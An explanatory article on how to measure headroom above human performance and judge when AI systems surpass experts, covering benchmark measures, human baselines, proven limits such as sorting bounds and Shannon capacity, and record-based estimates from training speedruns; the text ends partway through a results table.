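# Headroom above human performance: how to find it, and how to tell when a system has passed human experts

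## What headroom means, and which humans it is measured against

Headroom is the gap between a stated level of human performance at a task and the best possible performance, on the same measure, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the running time of a program. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to estimate how much better than people a machine could become at a kind of work, regardless of how good machines are today. The human reference level is the performance of particular people with particular amounts of time, tools and incentives. The ceiling is the best result any agent could achieve, whether someone has calculated it or can only estimate it.

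Tic-tac-toe has no headroom over a careful player. Most adults can learn correct play in an afternoon, and no machine can do better than draw against someone who plays correctly. In chess, the best humans left at least several hundred rating points of headroom. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the strongest programs are now rated that far above the best humans. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of ten points out of eleven. Nobody knows how much headroom remains above the programs, because nobody has calculated the result of perfect play from the opening position, though handicap games give some idea.

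A system is superhuman at a task when it is reliably better than the best humans on a stated measure under stated conditions. Chess programs easily meet this definition, but no tic-tac-toe program can, because the best humans already play the game perfectly.

Headroom matters to AI forecasters because it affects what happens after a system catches up with experts. Human expertise depends on career length, brain size and the rewards on offer, and there is no general reason to expect it to reach the limit of a task. In tic-tac-toe it does, so a system that reaches the human level can't improve further. Chess programs, however, passed the world champion and kept improving for decades. A forecast for software, sales or scientific research therefore depends heavily on whether the work is more like tic-tac-toe or chess.

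The question matters most for AI research, since systems that are good at it could speed up the development of their own successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on experimental research taste, meaning skill in designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time that human experts did to reach the same scores (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. This raised its probability of runaway progress through research taste alone from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for the arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues. The trend can continue only while there is room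 above the experts, so the forecast depends on an estimate of headroom, even if only an implicit one.

### The measure comes first

Suppose an inspector judges 98% of cases correctly and a machine judges 99% correctly. The machine is one percentage point more accurate and makes half as many errors, so the headroom above the inspector can look small or large depending on the measure. It can also be measured in money. Over a million cases a year, the machine avoids 10,000 errors, which saves $1,000 if each error costs ten cents and $10 million if each costs $1,000. An estimate of headroom means little until someone has chosen the measure. They should choose it before the results come in, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the measure that gives the answer they want.

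Even in tic-tac-toe, headroom depends on the measure. There is none when players are scored on their results against correct play. But when they are scored on the share of games they win against ordinary, distracted people, a player who knows which openings tend to trap such people can do better than one who merely never loses.

Published test scores raise the same difficulty. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University, human experts answered 81.3% correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model, new at the time, answered 87.7% of the benchmark's "diamond" set correctly. The difference is 6.4 points, or about a third of the errors that the experts made. How much of the headroom the model had used up depends on the ceiling as well. If *h* is the human score, *s* the system's score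 and *c* the ceiling, the share used up is

(*s* − *h*) / (*c* − *h*).

With a ceiling of 100%, this comes to 34%. If the answer key were wrong on one question in twenty, a perfect scientist would score about 95%, and the same model would have covered 47% of the distance. Irreducible error, which even a perfect performer makes because the outcome depends partly on chance, also lowers the ceiling.

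Ratios can also mislead, because they depend on where zero is set. Jaffe and Sherburn report each model's final score on a scale that puts zero at a deliberately weak submission and one at the best expert's result. If the weak submission scores 50, the expert 60 and a model 65 (invented figures), the model is 8% better than the expert on the raw scale and 50% better on the rescaled one. The rescaling is sensible, since anybody can reach the weak score, but a reader told that a model is "one and a half times as good as an expert" needs to know that the scores were rescaled.

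The *TasteVal* results also include an unusually clear case of two measures showing different trends for the same runs. One measure, the compute multiplier, divides the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model took 20, the multiplier is two. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The other measure ignores computing time and compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's. It doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, without accelerating. A likely reason is that this sort of research makes most of its gains early, so a model whose final result is only modestly better than the expert's may have passed the expert's result many hours before the end.

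Which measure is better depends on its use. A forecaster of AI progress wants to compare computing time, because laboratories have a limited supply of it, while someone who needs the best achievable result and doesn't mind waiting would compare final scores. When a model is compared directly with the expert, the compute multiplier does not count anything the model achieves beyond the expert's final score, because there is no expert time to divide by. Jaffe and Sherburn get around this by comparing the newest models with another AI model and converting the result into human units. The gap in cost is wider than the gap on either measure. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost roughly one-thirtieth as much as an average run by a human expert.

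### The ceiling of a test and the ceiling of a domain

A test has a maximum score, but skill in the domain it covers can usually extend well beyond what that score requires. A system that gets the maximum score may have any level of skill above that requirement.

One example is the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced scores of 42 out of 42 for their AI systems. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and a separate evaluation followed. Xiaohongshu, whose app is known abroad as RedNote, said that the competition's committee had organised the marking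 and that the rules barred human help, including choosing among several solutions. The scores are the companies' own account, and they did not publish enough detail for outsiders to compare the number of attempts or the computing resources used.

Seven of the 666 students who took part also scored 42, so, as the newspaper points out, it would be wrong to conclude that AI had outperformed all humans. No result on that exam could have supported the conclusion, because 42 was the maximum score. A system as able as a strong student and one ten times as able would both have scored 42.

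The exam was more informative in 2025, when the best humans were visibly ahead. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 that year, while five students had full marks, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). The step from 35 to 42 is real progress, if the companies' reports are accurate, but it used up the last seven points available. *Premieră mondială* also describes four more perfect scores on the 2026 problems, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. These deserve less weight than scores from the organisers' marking, because a partner at an investment firm ran the test himself and used AI agents as the markers.

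Asharq Al-Awsat reported the Olympiad results alongside a test of 25 unpublished research problems, on which every model the researchers had tried up to then scored below 10%. Those low scores don't measure how much headroom mathematics has, but they show that problems harder than the Olympiad's could still separate one solver from another. Examiners could also learn more from an easy exam by changing what they measure. They could time the solutions, or give the system every Olympiad paper for the next ten years and count how often it drops a point. A system that always scores 42 is better than a student who does so once, which is why the definition of superhuman includes the word "reliably".

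Tests can also mislead about ordinary work. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, and hundreds of experts helped to build it. Models matched industry professionals on it shortly after its release. Yet *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, observed in February 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted. The essay's explanation is that benchmark builders need tasks they can score quickly and often, so they pick clean, self-contained ones, while much of a real job is neither. The essay then tests AI agents on three pieces of work from Epoch AI. One agent rebuilt the web page for an economic model and got many of the numbers wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small faults that starting again seemed easier. The agents that had to move a finished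 article onto a publishing site struggled with copying and invented the footnotes. This was an informal exercise with the models of early 2026, judged by one person, but it gives a fair idea of which parts of professionals' work the benchmark left out.

Test designers can deliberately leave room above expert performance. Every *TasteVal* task had to have a best achievable score far beyond what experts reach, on a continuous scale with no pass mark. For most of the tasks, that score is a theoretical limit of the data. Experts can then do well without reaching the top of the scale, and a system that outperforms them still gets a meaningful score.

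### Which humans

"Human level" can refer to a wide range of people. An employer considering automating a job cares mostly about the median worker in it. AI researchers tend to compare their systems with experts, who range from graduate students to people with thirty years of practice. The definition of superhuman requires a system to outperform the best individual. In most fields, however, people do difficult work in teams. Chip designers and surgeons work together using software and instruments, and a good organisation gives each part of a problem to whoever knows most about it. The best team with its tools is therefore a higher level than the best individual. The highest level is a field's accumulated record, meaning the best result anyone has ever produced on each problem.

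The ceiling is fixed, so headroom shrinks as the reference level moves up this scale. A task can have a lot of room above the median worker but hardly any above the record. A system that has read the record can match it by copying, so only a result that goes beyond the record is clear evidence of something new.

A 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced several of these levels from one set of answers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that around forty strong mathematicians, some of them undergraduates and some specialists, formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 very hard problems with internet access. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time but long since overtaken, solved 22%. If a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the human score was 35%, and o4-mini solved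 no problem that all the teams had missed.

The average team's score is unfair to the humans because the harder problems came from four specialities and no team had an expert in all four, while the pooled score is too generous because it gives the humans eight attempts at each problem and the model one. Epoch AI put the fair figure for the competition at 20–30%. It also estimated how the humans would have scored on the full FrontierMath benchmark, which has a different mix of problems, by reweighting the results by difficulty. This gave about 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled teams. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so there is little reason to trust the estimates for the humans. Seven of the competition's 23 problems were general enough for a good undergraduate, and only eight teams took part, so the results could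 show little more than that the model performed at roughly the teams' level.

The tools people are allowed to use affect the comparison as much as the choice of people does. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI applications for a simulated business user, two people attempted each task with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, running the model Opus 4.8. The AI agent in the comparison also used Opus 4.8, and on most tasks it scored below the stronger of the two people. This comparison measures how much a person adds to the model, and two people per task is a small sample even for that. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, because they wanted to measure human judgment separately from AI advice. The same AI programmer carried out the experiments for both people and models.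 For someone deciding whether to employ people, the *AppSci-Bench* rule is more realistic, since few programmers now work without AI assistance. Under that rule, however, the human reference level rises each time a better model appears.

### How long the humans get

The most instructive evidence on time comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning research tasks published in November 2024 by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. One task is to run an experiment on how a model's performance grows with its size, another is to adapt the language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and a third is to write a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor. METR compared AI agents with more than 60 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

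Whether AI agents outperformed human experts at this research depended on the time allowed. AI Index reports that with a budget of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so the figures don't measure the systems of 2026, but they show why a claim that AI agents are better than experts needs to state the time budget.

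In the chart of these results, a budget is the time limit per run multiplied by the number of attempts. The experts worked in eight-hour sessions, so 32 hours of human effort means the best of four sessions, not one person working for 32 hours. Part of the human advantage at 32 hours therefore comes from having several people try and keeping the best result, much as in the pooled score at the mathematics competition. A single expert with four working days might have done better or worse than that.

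People starting an unfamiliar problem must first spend time reading the instructions and getting the equipment working, so a two-hour limit stops them before much of their effort has produced results. Epoch AI similarly says that more time might have raised its mathematicians' scores substantially. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while the model took between five and 20 minutes per problem.

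The ceiling also depends on the time allowed. The best program that any agent could write in two hours may be worse than the best possible program, so an estimate of headroom has to use the same time limit for human performance and the ceiling, or explain why it doesn't. The right limit depends on the work. A doctor in an emergency department has minutes, so a comparison that gave her a week would be useless. A laboratory looking for a new material can spend years, so a system's lead after two hours doesn't yet give the laboratory the evidence it needs. Where the work has no natural time limit, scores at several durations are much more useful than a score at one.

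### What a sound human baseline requires

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test as the system. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 papers compared their models with human performance and 305 did not. Anyone who uses one of those 305 papers to make a claim about human-level performance has to get the human figure elsewhere, usually from other people tested under other conditions.

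*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most general recent advice. It recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The test questions should be private, so that systems cannot have trained on them, and an independent party should audit both the questions and the results. The paper then recommends reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty in that figure. The figure is uncertain because the tasks may be poor, may be too similar to one another or may fail to isolate the ability in question, and because an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

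Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This suits their purpose, which is to measure how close AI has come to people's general abilities, but it is rather poorly suited to studying headroom in a profession. A thousand adults chosen at random will include very few radiologists and probably nobody who writes kernels, so a system could outperform 99% of them and still be far worse than the people who do the work. A claim about experts needs a sample of experts, and whoever reports the test has to say who those experts were.

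*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already sets a standard for such reports when AI models are tested for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the conditions of the human test and any important difference between it and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. These items apply equally well outside chemistry and biology, and would have answered most of the questions about the Olympiad scores and the mathematics competition.

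Even a well-reported human sample may not include the best people in a profession. Burnell and colleagues consider using the highest score in the human sample as a bar for AI systems, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If *n* people are drawn at random from a profession and the test ranks them by skill alone, the best of them is, on average, better than a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the profession. That puts the best of two at the 67th percentile, the best of three at the 75th and the best of 99 at the 99th. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two experts per task. They recruited people with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for four to 16 hours beforehand, so their pool was well above the average of the profession. Even so, a model that beats the best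 of two or three such people has beaten a strong researcher, and there are probably many stronger ones who never took the test. Chess avoided this problem because its players had been ranked by their games against one another for decades, so IBM knew whom to invite.

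## Calculating the best possible performance

For some tasks, mathematicians can calculate the best possible performance, or at least prove that it lies between two numbers. Suppose the goal is to minimize some quantity, such as the number of steps. Any method that works proves that the minimum is no higher than the number it achieves, so the best known method gives an upper bound. A lower bound is a number that provably no method can beat, including methods nobody has invented yet. If the two bounds are equal, that number is the best possible performance.

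### Counting the possibilities

Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time is the textbook example. Five items can be in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the sorter has to find out which. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, which is too few, while seven can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128. In general, sorting *n* items takes at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, rounded up, where *n*! is the number of possible orders.

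Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. The first two comparisons are within two separate pairs, and the third is between the larger items of those pairs. Three items are then in order, and a fourth is known to be smaller than the largest of them. Placing the fifth item among the three takes two comparisons, starting with the middle one. Placing the fourth item takes at most two more, because at most three items remain to compare it with. Someone who knows this procedure has no headroom above them, because even a more intelligent competitor can't guarantee to sort five items in fewer comparisons.

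The counting bound isn't always achievable. The Ford–Johnson method, published in 1959, meets it for every list of up to 11 items, but 12 items need 30 comparisons where the bound gives 29. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) uses an exhaustive computer search to prove that lists of 16, 17 and 18 items need 46, 50 and 54 comparisons. Each figure is one more than the counting bound, and the Ford–Johnson method already achieves all three, so there is no room for improvement at those lengths. The result for 16 items disproved a conjecture by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that 45 comparisons would be enough.

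A programmer may care about something other than the number of comparisons, such as the number of instructions. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system trained to write short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time. Its program for three items had 17 instructions, while the best human program had 18. For five items it had 42 instructions and the human program had 46, and for four items both had 28. The human program for three items already used the minimum of three comparisons. AlphaDev's program was one instruction shorter because an earlier step had already put two of the items in order, so a later step could find the smaller of two numbers instead of the smallest of three.

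Speed is a third measure, since a shorter program is useful mainly if it runs faster. Mankowitz and colleagues report that their routines made a standard programming library up to 70% faster on lists of five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. For five items, they added a 43-instruction version to the library because it led to more efficient code than the 42-instruction one.

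### The Shannon limit

A noisy radio link has a ceiling of a different kind. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon proved that a link with bandwidth *W* and a given signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise) can carry information reliably only at rates below

*W* log₂(1 + SNR).

Shannon also proved that a long code chosen at random will, with the right decoder, almost certainly work at any rate below the channel's capacity. Codes can therefore get as close to that limit as we like. However, the obvious decoder compares the received signal with every possible message, which takes far too long for messages of useful length. Engineers therefore knew how well a code could perform, but not how to build a practical one that performed that well.

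They measure the remaining gap in decibels (dB). A gap of *g* decibels means that a code needs 10^(*g*/10) times the least power that could do the job. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a history of the subject, give these gaps, each at the code's own transmission rate and with no more than about one wrong bit in 100,000:

| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
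|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| Best later code, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

The gap remained for decades, and some specialists stopped expecting anyone to close it. A 1971 workshop in Florida became famous for a talk remembered as "coding is dead". When Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes in 1993, many colleagues assumed their calculations were off by 3 dB. Other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. A turbo encoder encodes the message twice, the second time after shuffling its bits. Two decoders then exchange estimates of each bit, improving them with each round.

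According to Costello and Forney, the two codes take about the same effort to decode, so faster electronics don't explain the jump from the NASA standard. Electronics did matter to the final step, to within 0.04 dB. The codes that achieved it refine ones that Robert Gallager invented around 1960, which were far too complex for the equipment of the time and which most of the field forgot for more than 30 years. Shannon's formula correctly gave the size of the available improvement throughout, but a forecaster in 1971 could not have used it to predict when the improvement would come.

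It does rule out much further progress on this measure. With a gap of 0.04 dB, even a perfect code could save only about 1% of the power. That code worked on blocks of ten million bits, though, and any code that runs close to the limit needs long blocks. Long blocks would delay a telephone call too much, so the best achievable performance there is lower than Shannon's limit.

### Optimality gaps

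Many practical problems have a best answer that nobody can find by trying every option. A courier with a depot and 19 stops has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Solvers calculate a lower bound on the length of the best trip, usually by solving an easier problem with some of the rules removed. For example, every stop on a round trip needs one road in and one road out. If a planner adds up the two shortest roads at each stop and halves the total, no round trip can be shorter than the result. The chosen roads generally don't form a single round trip, so the bound is too low. Better solvers put some of the missing rules back, which raises the bound towards the true minimum.

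The difference between the best known answer and the bound is the optimality gap. Suppose an experienced dispatcher plans a tour of 105 km and a solver proves that no tour is shorter than 100 km. Then no one could cut more than 5 km, or 4.8%, from the dispatcher's tour. If the solver also finds a tour of 102 km, the headroom is between 2.9% and 4.8%. Both figures can be calculated without knowing the shortest tour. The method also works at a very large scale. For a well-known test problem with about 1.9 million places around the world, the best known tour is within about 0.05% of a proven lower bound.

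### Solved games

A game is solved when somebody has calculated the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In a project that began in 1989, they had worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. A human who never loses to a perfect opponent therefore has the best possible record against it. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, came close to never losing at all, with fewer than ten losses in about four decades of serious play.

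Poker needs a different definition because the players can't see each other's cards and luck affects every hand. Michael Bowling's group, also at Alberta, reported in 2015 that it had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The group calculated a strategy that loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand on average, even against the opponent best able to beat it. This loss is also an optimality gap, and it is too small to detect in a lifetime of play.

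As in tic-tac-toe, the best possible performance is different when measured by results against ordinary players. A professional who studies a weak opponent's habits may win money from that opponent faster than the solved strategy would.

### Noise ceilings

Wrong or disputed answers in the key lower the score that a perfect performer would get, as in the GPQA example. That score is called the noise ceiling, and researchers can estimate it from how often experts agree with one another.

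As an invented example, suppose radiologists sort scans into cancer and no cancer, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 82% of scans, *p* is 90%. If one radiologist's opinions serve as the answer key, a perfect reader would score 90%, because the key is wrong on the other 10%. A second radiologist would score 82%, despite being right on 90% of scans. The measured headroom is therefore eight points, although the real headroom is ten. A system that scores 86% against this key is actually right on 95% of scans and makes half as many errors as the radiologists. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would conclude that the system had covered less than a quarter of the headroom.

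The weakest assumption in this calculation is that experts make their mistakes independently. Radiologists who trained from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes, which would make them agree more than their accuracy justifies and make the estimated ceiling too high. A system trained on their opinions can learn those mistakes and outscore a reader who is always right. The best remedy is a better answer key, such as one based on biopsy results instead of opinions. A panel of experts who discuss the disputed scans is cheaper but can still share a mistake. When outcomes depend partly on chance, as in forecasting, chance also limits the best possible score, and correcting the answer key can't remove that limit.

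### Bounds that are too loose

A lower bound can be correct but give almost no information. Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third and takes up much of the computing time in modern AI, has several such bounds. The textbook method for 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, and by 1971 other mathematicians had proved that six are too few. Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method that uses 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, as Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon gave a method with the same count that doesn't need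 complex numbers.

The minimum number of multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices is between 34 and 48, according to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026). The improvement from Strassen's 49 to 48 may therefore have used up anywhere from a fifteenth to all of the headroom.

A much more ambitious bound came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a preprint, written by an unnamed internal model, claiming that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The best earlier lower bound on the exponent was 2, which follows from the answer containing *n*² numbers. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the computer-checked part of the proof covers only a narrower statement, for methods without division. Kasanmascheff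 mentions a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2. Independent confirmation was still pending in early December, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

Even if the proof is right, it adds nothing for small matrices. With *n* = 4, the formula gives 12 multiplications, which is fewer than the 16 numbers in the answer and much weaker than the bound of 34. Bounds of this type describe how the number of operations grows as a problem becomes very large, so anyone using one should calculate it for the size they care about.

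Counting multiplications also leaves out the other operations a method needs. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version of the 48-multiplication method that needs 204 other operations, mostly additions and subtractions. The textbook method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, so the new method does more than twice as many operations when the entries are individual numbers. It saves work only when each of the 16 entries is itself a large block of numbers, because multiplying two blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

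When a bound is loose, a failed search does not show that the record is optimal. In one experiment in *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent tried to improve on the best known sorting network for 31 items. A sorting network sorts any data with the same fixed list of compare-and-swap steps. The record was 180 steps, and the proven lower bound was 141. The agent failed to beat the record, but it correctly did not claim in its report that 179 steps are impossible. Its searches had all started from the record network, so they covered only a small part of the possibilities.

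The way a search fails can be evidence about whether a better solution exists. Andreini and colleagues trained a neural network to find methods for multiplying 3×3 matrices. It found a method with 23 multiplications that was as exact as the computer's arithmetic allowed. With 22, the error in the runs they followed kept shrinking only while the numbers inside the method kept growing, as happens when a method approaches an exact answer it can never reach. They take this as evidence, but not proof, that 23 is the minimum, because a different method with 22 could still exist.

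### Bounds that hold for one version of the problem

A method that multiplies two 3x3 matrices using only whole-number coefficients needs at least 23 multiplications. Tomar (2026) proved this in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* by ruling out about 75 million candidate starting points for a method with 22, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the calculation. Julian Laderman had published such a method with 23 multiplications in 1976, so a person reached the best possible performance half a century before anyone could prove it. Tomar's result doesn't cover methods that use fractions, for which the minimum may be anywhere from 19 to 23, so Laderman's method may still have headroom of up to four multiplications if fractions are allowed.

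The minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list also depends on the rules. Sorting eleven items takes 26 comparisons if each one can be chosen after seeing the results of earlier ones. If all the comparisons must be fixed in advance, as in a sorting network, the minimum is 35, as *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved. A programmer who has written a 35-comparison network therefore has no headroom, though measuring it against the minimum of 26 would suggest that nine comparisons could be saved.

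Researchers can also easily state a bound more broadly than the proof allows. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that a brute-force search of roughly 10³² programs had proved that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) then presented a 14-instruction program in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. That program contains a loop, which the original search may not have allowed, so Neri added a 15-instruction program without one. The search probably missed this program because it covered only some of the processor's instructions and ways of using memory. The 15-instruction program relies on a small lookup table and on instructions that AlphaDev's programs don't seem to have used. Neri also wrote a simple program that compiled to 18 instructions but ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction program, depending on the processor and compiler.

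In communications, theorists proved in the 1960s that sequential decoding, then a leading method, could not work at rates above a certain "cut-off rate", which is lower than Shannon's limit. The proof applied only to that method, so it does not limit turbo codes, which use a different kind of decoder. An engineer who took the cut-off rate as the ceiling for all codes would have wrongly concluded that there was little left to gain.

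### Which calculation to try first

An estimate of the best possible performance should start with a written statement of the exact problem, including the allowed operations and the time limit, because every bound depends on these details. If the score counts agreement with reference answers, experts should then recheck a sample of those answers. This takes little effort, and a noise ceiling of 90% changes how every score should be interpreted.

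For other measures, the first step is to search the literature for an exact solution, since small versions of famous problems often have one. If there is none, calculating a bound from a counting argument, an information limit or a physical limit such as a processor's peak speed usually takes a single formula and a few hours. Problems with an enormous number of options, such as routing and scheduling, need a solver that reports a lower bound along with its best answer. A new exhaustive proof should come last, because it can take specialists years.

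After each calculation, the estimator should compare the bound with the best result anyone has achieved, and stop once the range is narrow enough for the decision. A delivery company that would buy new software only if it saved at least 10% can stop at an optimality gap of 4.8%. If the range is still too wide after the last calculation, the estimator has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence.

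## Estimating headroom where no limit can be calculated

For most tasks, such as planning a lesson or training a language model quickly, nobody knows how to calculate the best possible result, so an estimate of headroom has to rest on indirect signs. These include whether people or programs are still breaking records, whether extra effort still improves results, which human limits hold the work back, how large a handicap the better side can give, and how widely people differ in skill. All of these signs depend on who or what has tried the task so far, and it is easy to mistake the limits of those people and programs for the limit of the task.

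### Records that are still falling

A new record shows that the old one left room for improvement, so the total improvement since a given date is a minimum for the headroom above the record holder at that time. Estimating headroom this way requires a task with stable rules and equipment, dated results, and some idea of how many people were trying to break the record.

The NanoGPT speedrun has all of these. It is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, where loss measures how badly it predicts the text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules, which forbid changes to the training text and require enough repeat runs to establish, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Otherwise contributors could run a program many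 times and submit the luckiest run.

The first record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes, and by February 2025 the record was 3.00 minutes. METR (2026) counts 77 records from 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes. In June 2026, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from the AI company Recursive, reported a time of 77.5 seconds (1.29 minutes), about 35 times faster than the first record.

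This overstates the headroom above the best engineers of 2024, because the first program didn't use everything they knew. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea, with help from an AI model. Ideas taken directly from published papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the competition made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these factors account for roughly the whole improvement up to March 2026. An engineer who had read all the relevant papers could have started with a program much faster than the 45-minute one, though some of the software used in the records came out only after the competition began.

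Nobody can calculate the best possible time because nobody knows the least arithmetic needed to reach the target loss. A processor's peak speed gives the shortest time for a given amount of arithmetic, but most of the improvement came from reducing that amount. According to Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, everything else, such as using the processors more fully, made training only about 1.1 times faster. That figure is rough because Gundlach had AI models estimate the arithmetic for each record.

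A pause in the records is weak evidence of a ceiling. The speedrun record was still close to three minutes in July 2025, five months after it first got there. It then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes behind the fall, none of which saved more than about four seconds. *Aster* (2026) describes a typical small improvement, in which an AI system cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how the program uses memory. The 56 records between February 2025 and March 2026 improved the time by an average of only 1.3% each, but together they more than halved it.

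Records can also stop falling because people have stopped trying. Four months passed between the second and third speedrun records in 2024, and the record time then fell by four-fifths in less than seven weeks. Anyone estimating headroom should therefore count attempts as well as records, but data on failed attempts are usually missing. In a July 2026 post, METR warns that reports of AI contributions to such competitions favour successes, and that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort.

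Sometimes the way organisers measure a result limits how much it can improve. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes another speedrun, in which contributors cut the time from 41 minutes to 306 seconds. Checking whether the model had reached the target took 183 of those seconds, and the model passed at the first scheduled check. A better training method would now hardly improve the record unless the organisers checked earlier or faster. Someone who saw only the list of records might conclude that the training had little room left to improve.

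Headroom also depends on the rules. In January 2025, a contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by changing how the program splits text into units. The rules don't allow this, so the run did not count. Jordan also expects some of the winning methods to fail on much larger models, so the headroom in the competition may differ from the headroom in training commercial models.

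### Returns to extra effort

If ten times the time or staff still produces a clearly better result, ordinary work on the task falls short of the best possible result. Researchers can test this by giving comparable people or systems the same task with several budgets of time or staff, such as one, ten and a hundred days, and comparing the gain from each increase. RE-Bench's time budgets were a small version of this test.

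An AI company ran a larger version for Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, with 153 runs by 18 AI models. It used a separate track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which counts training steps (updates to the model) instead of seconds. The AI models had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim at the time was 2,600. These are the best runs of four of the models:

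| Model | Steps after one day | Final steps | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
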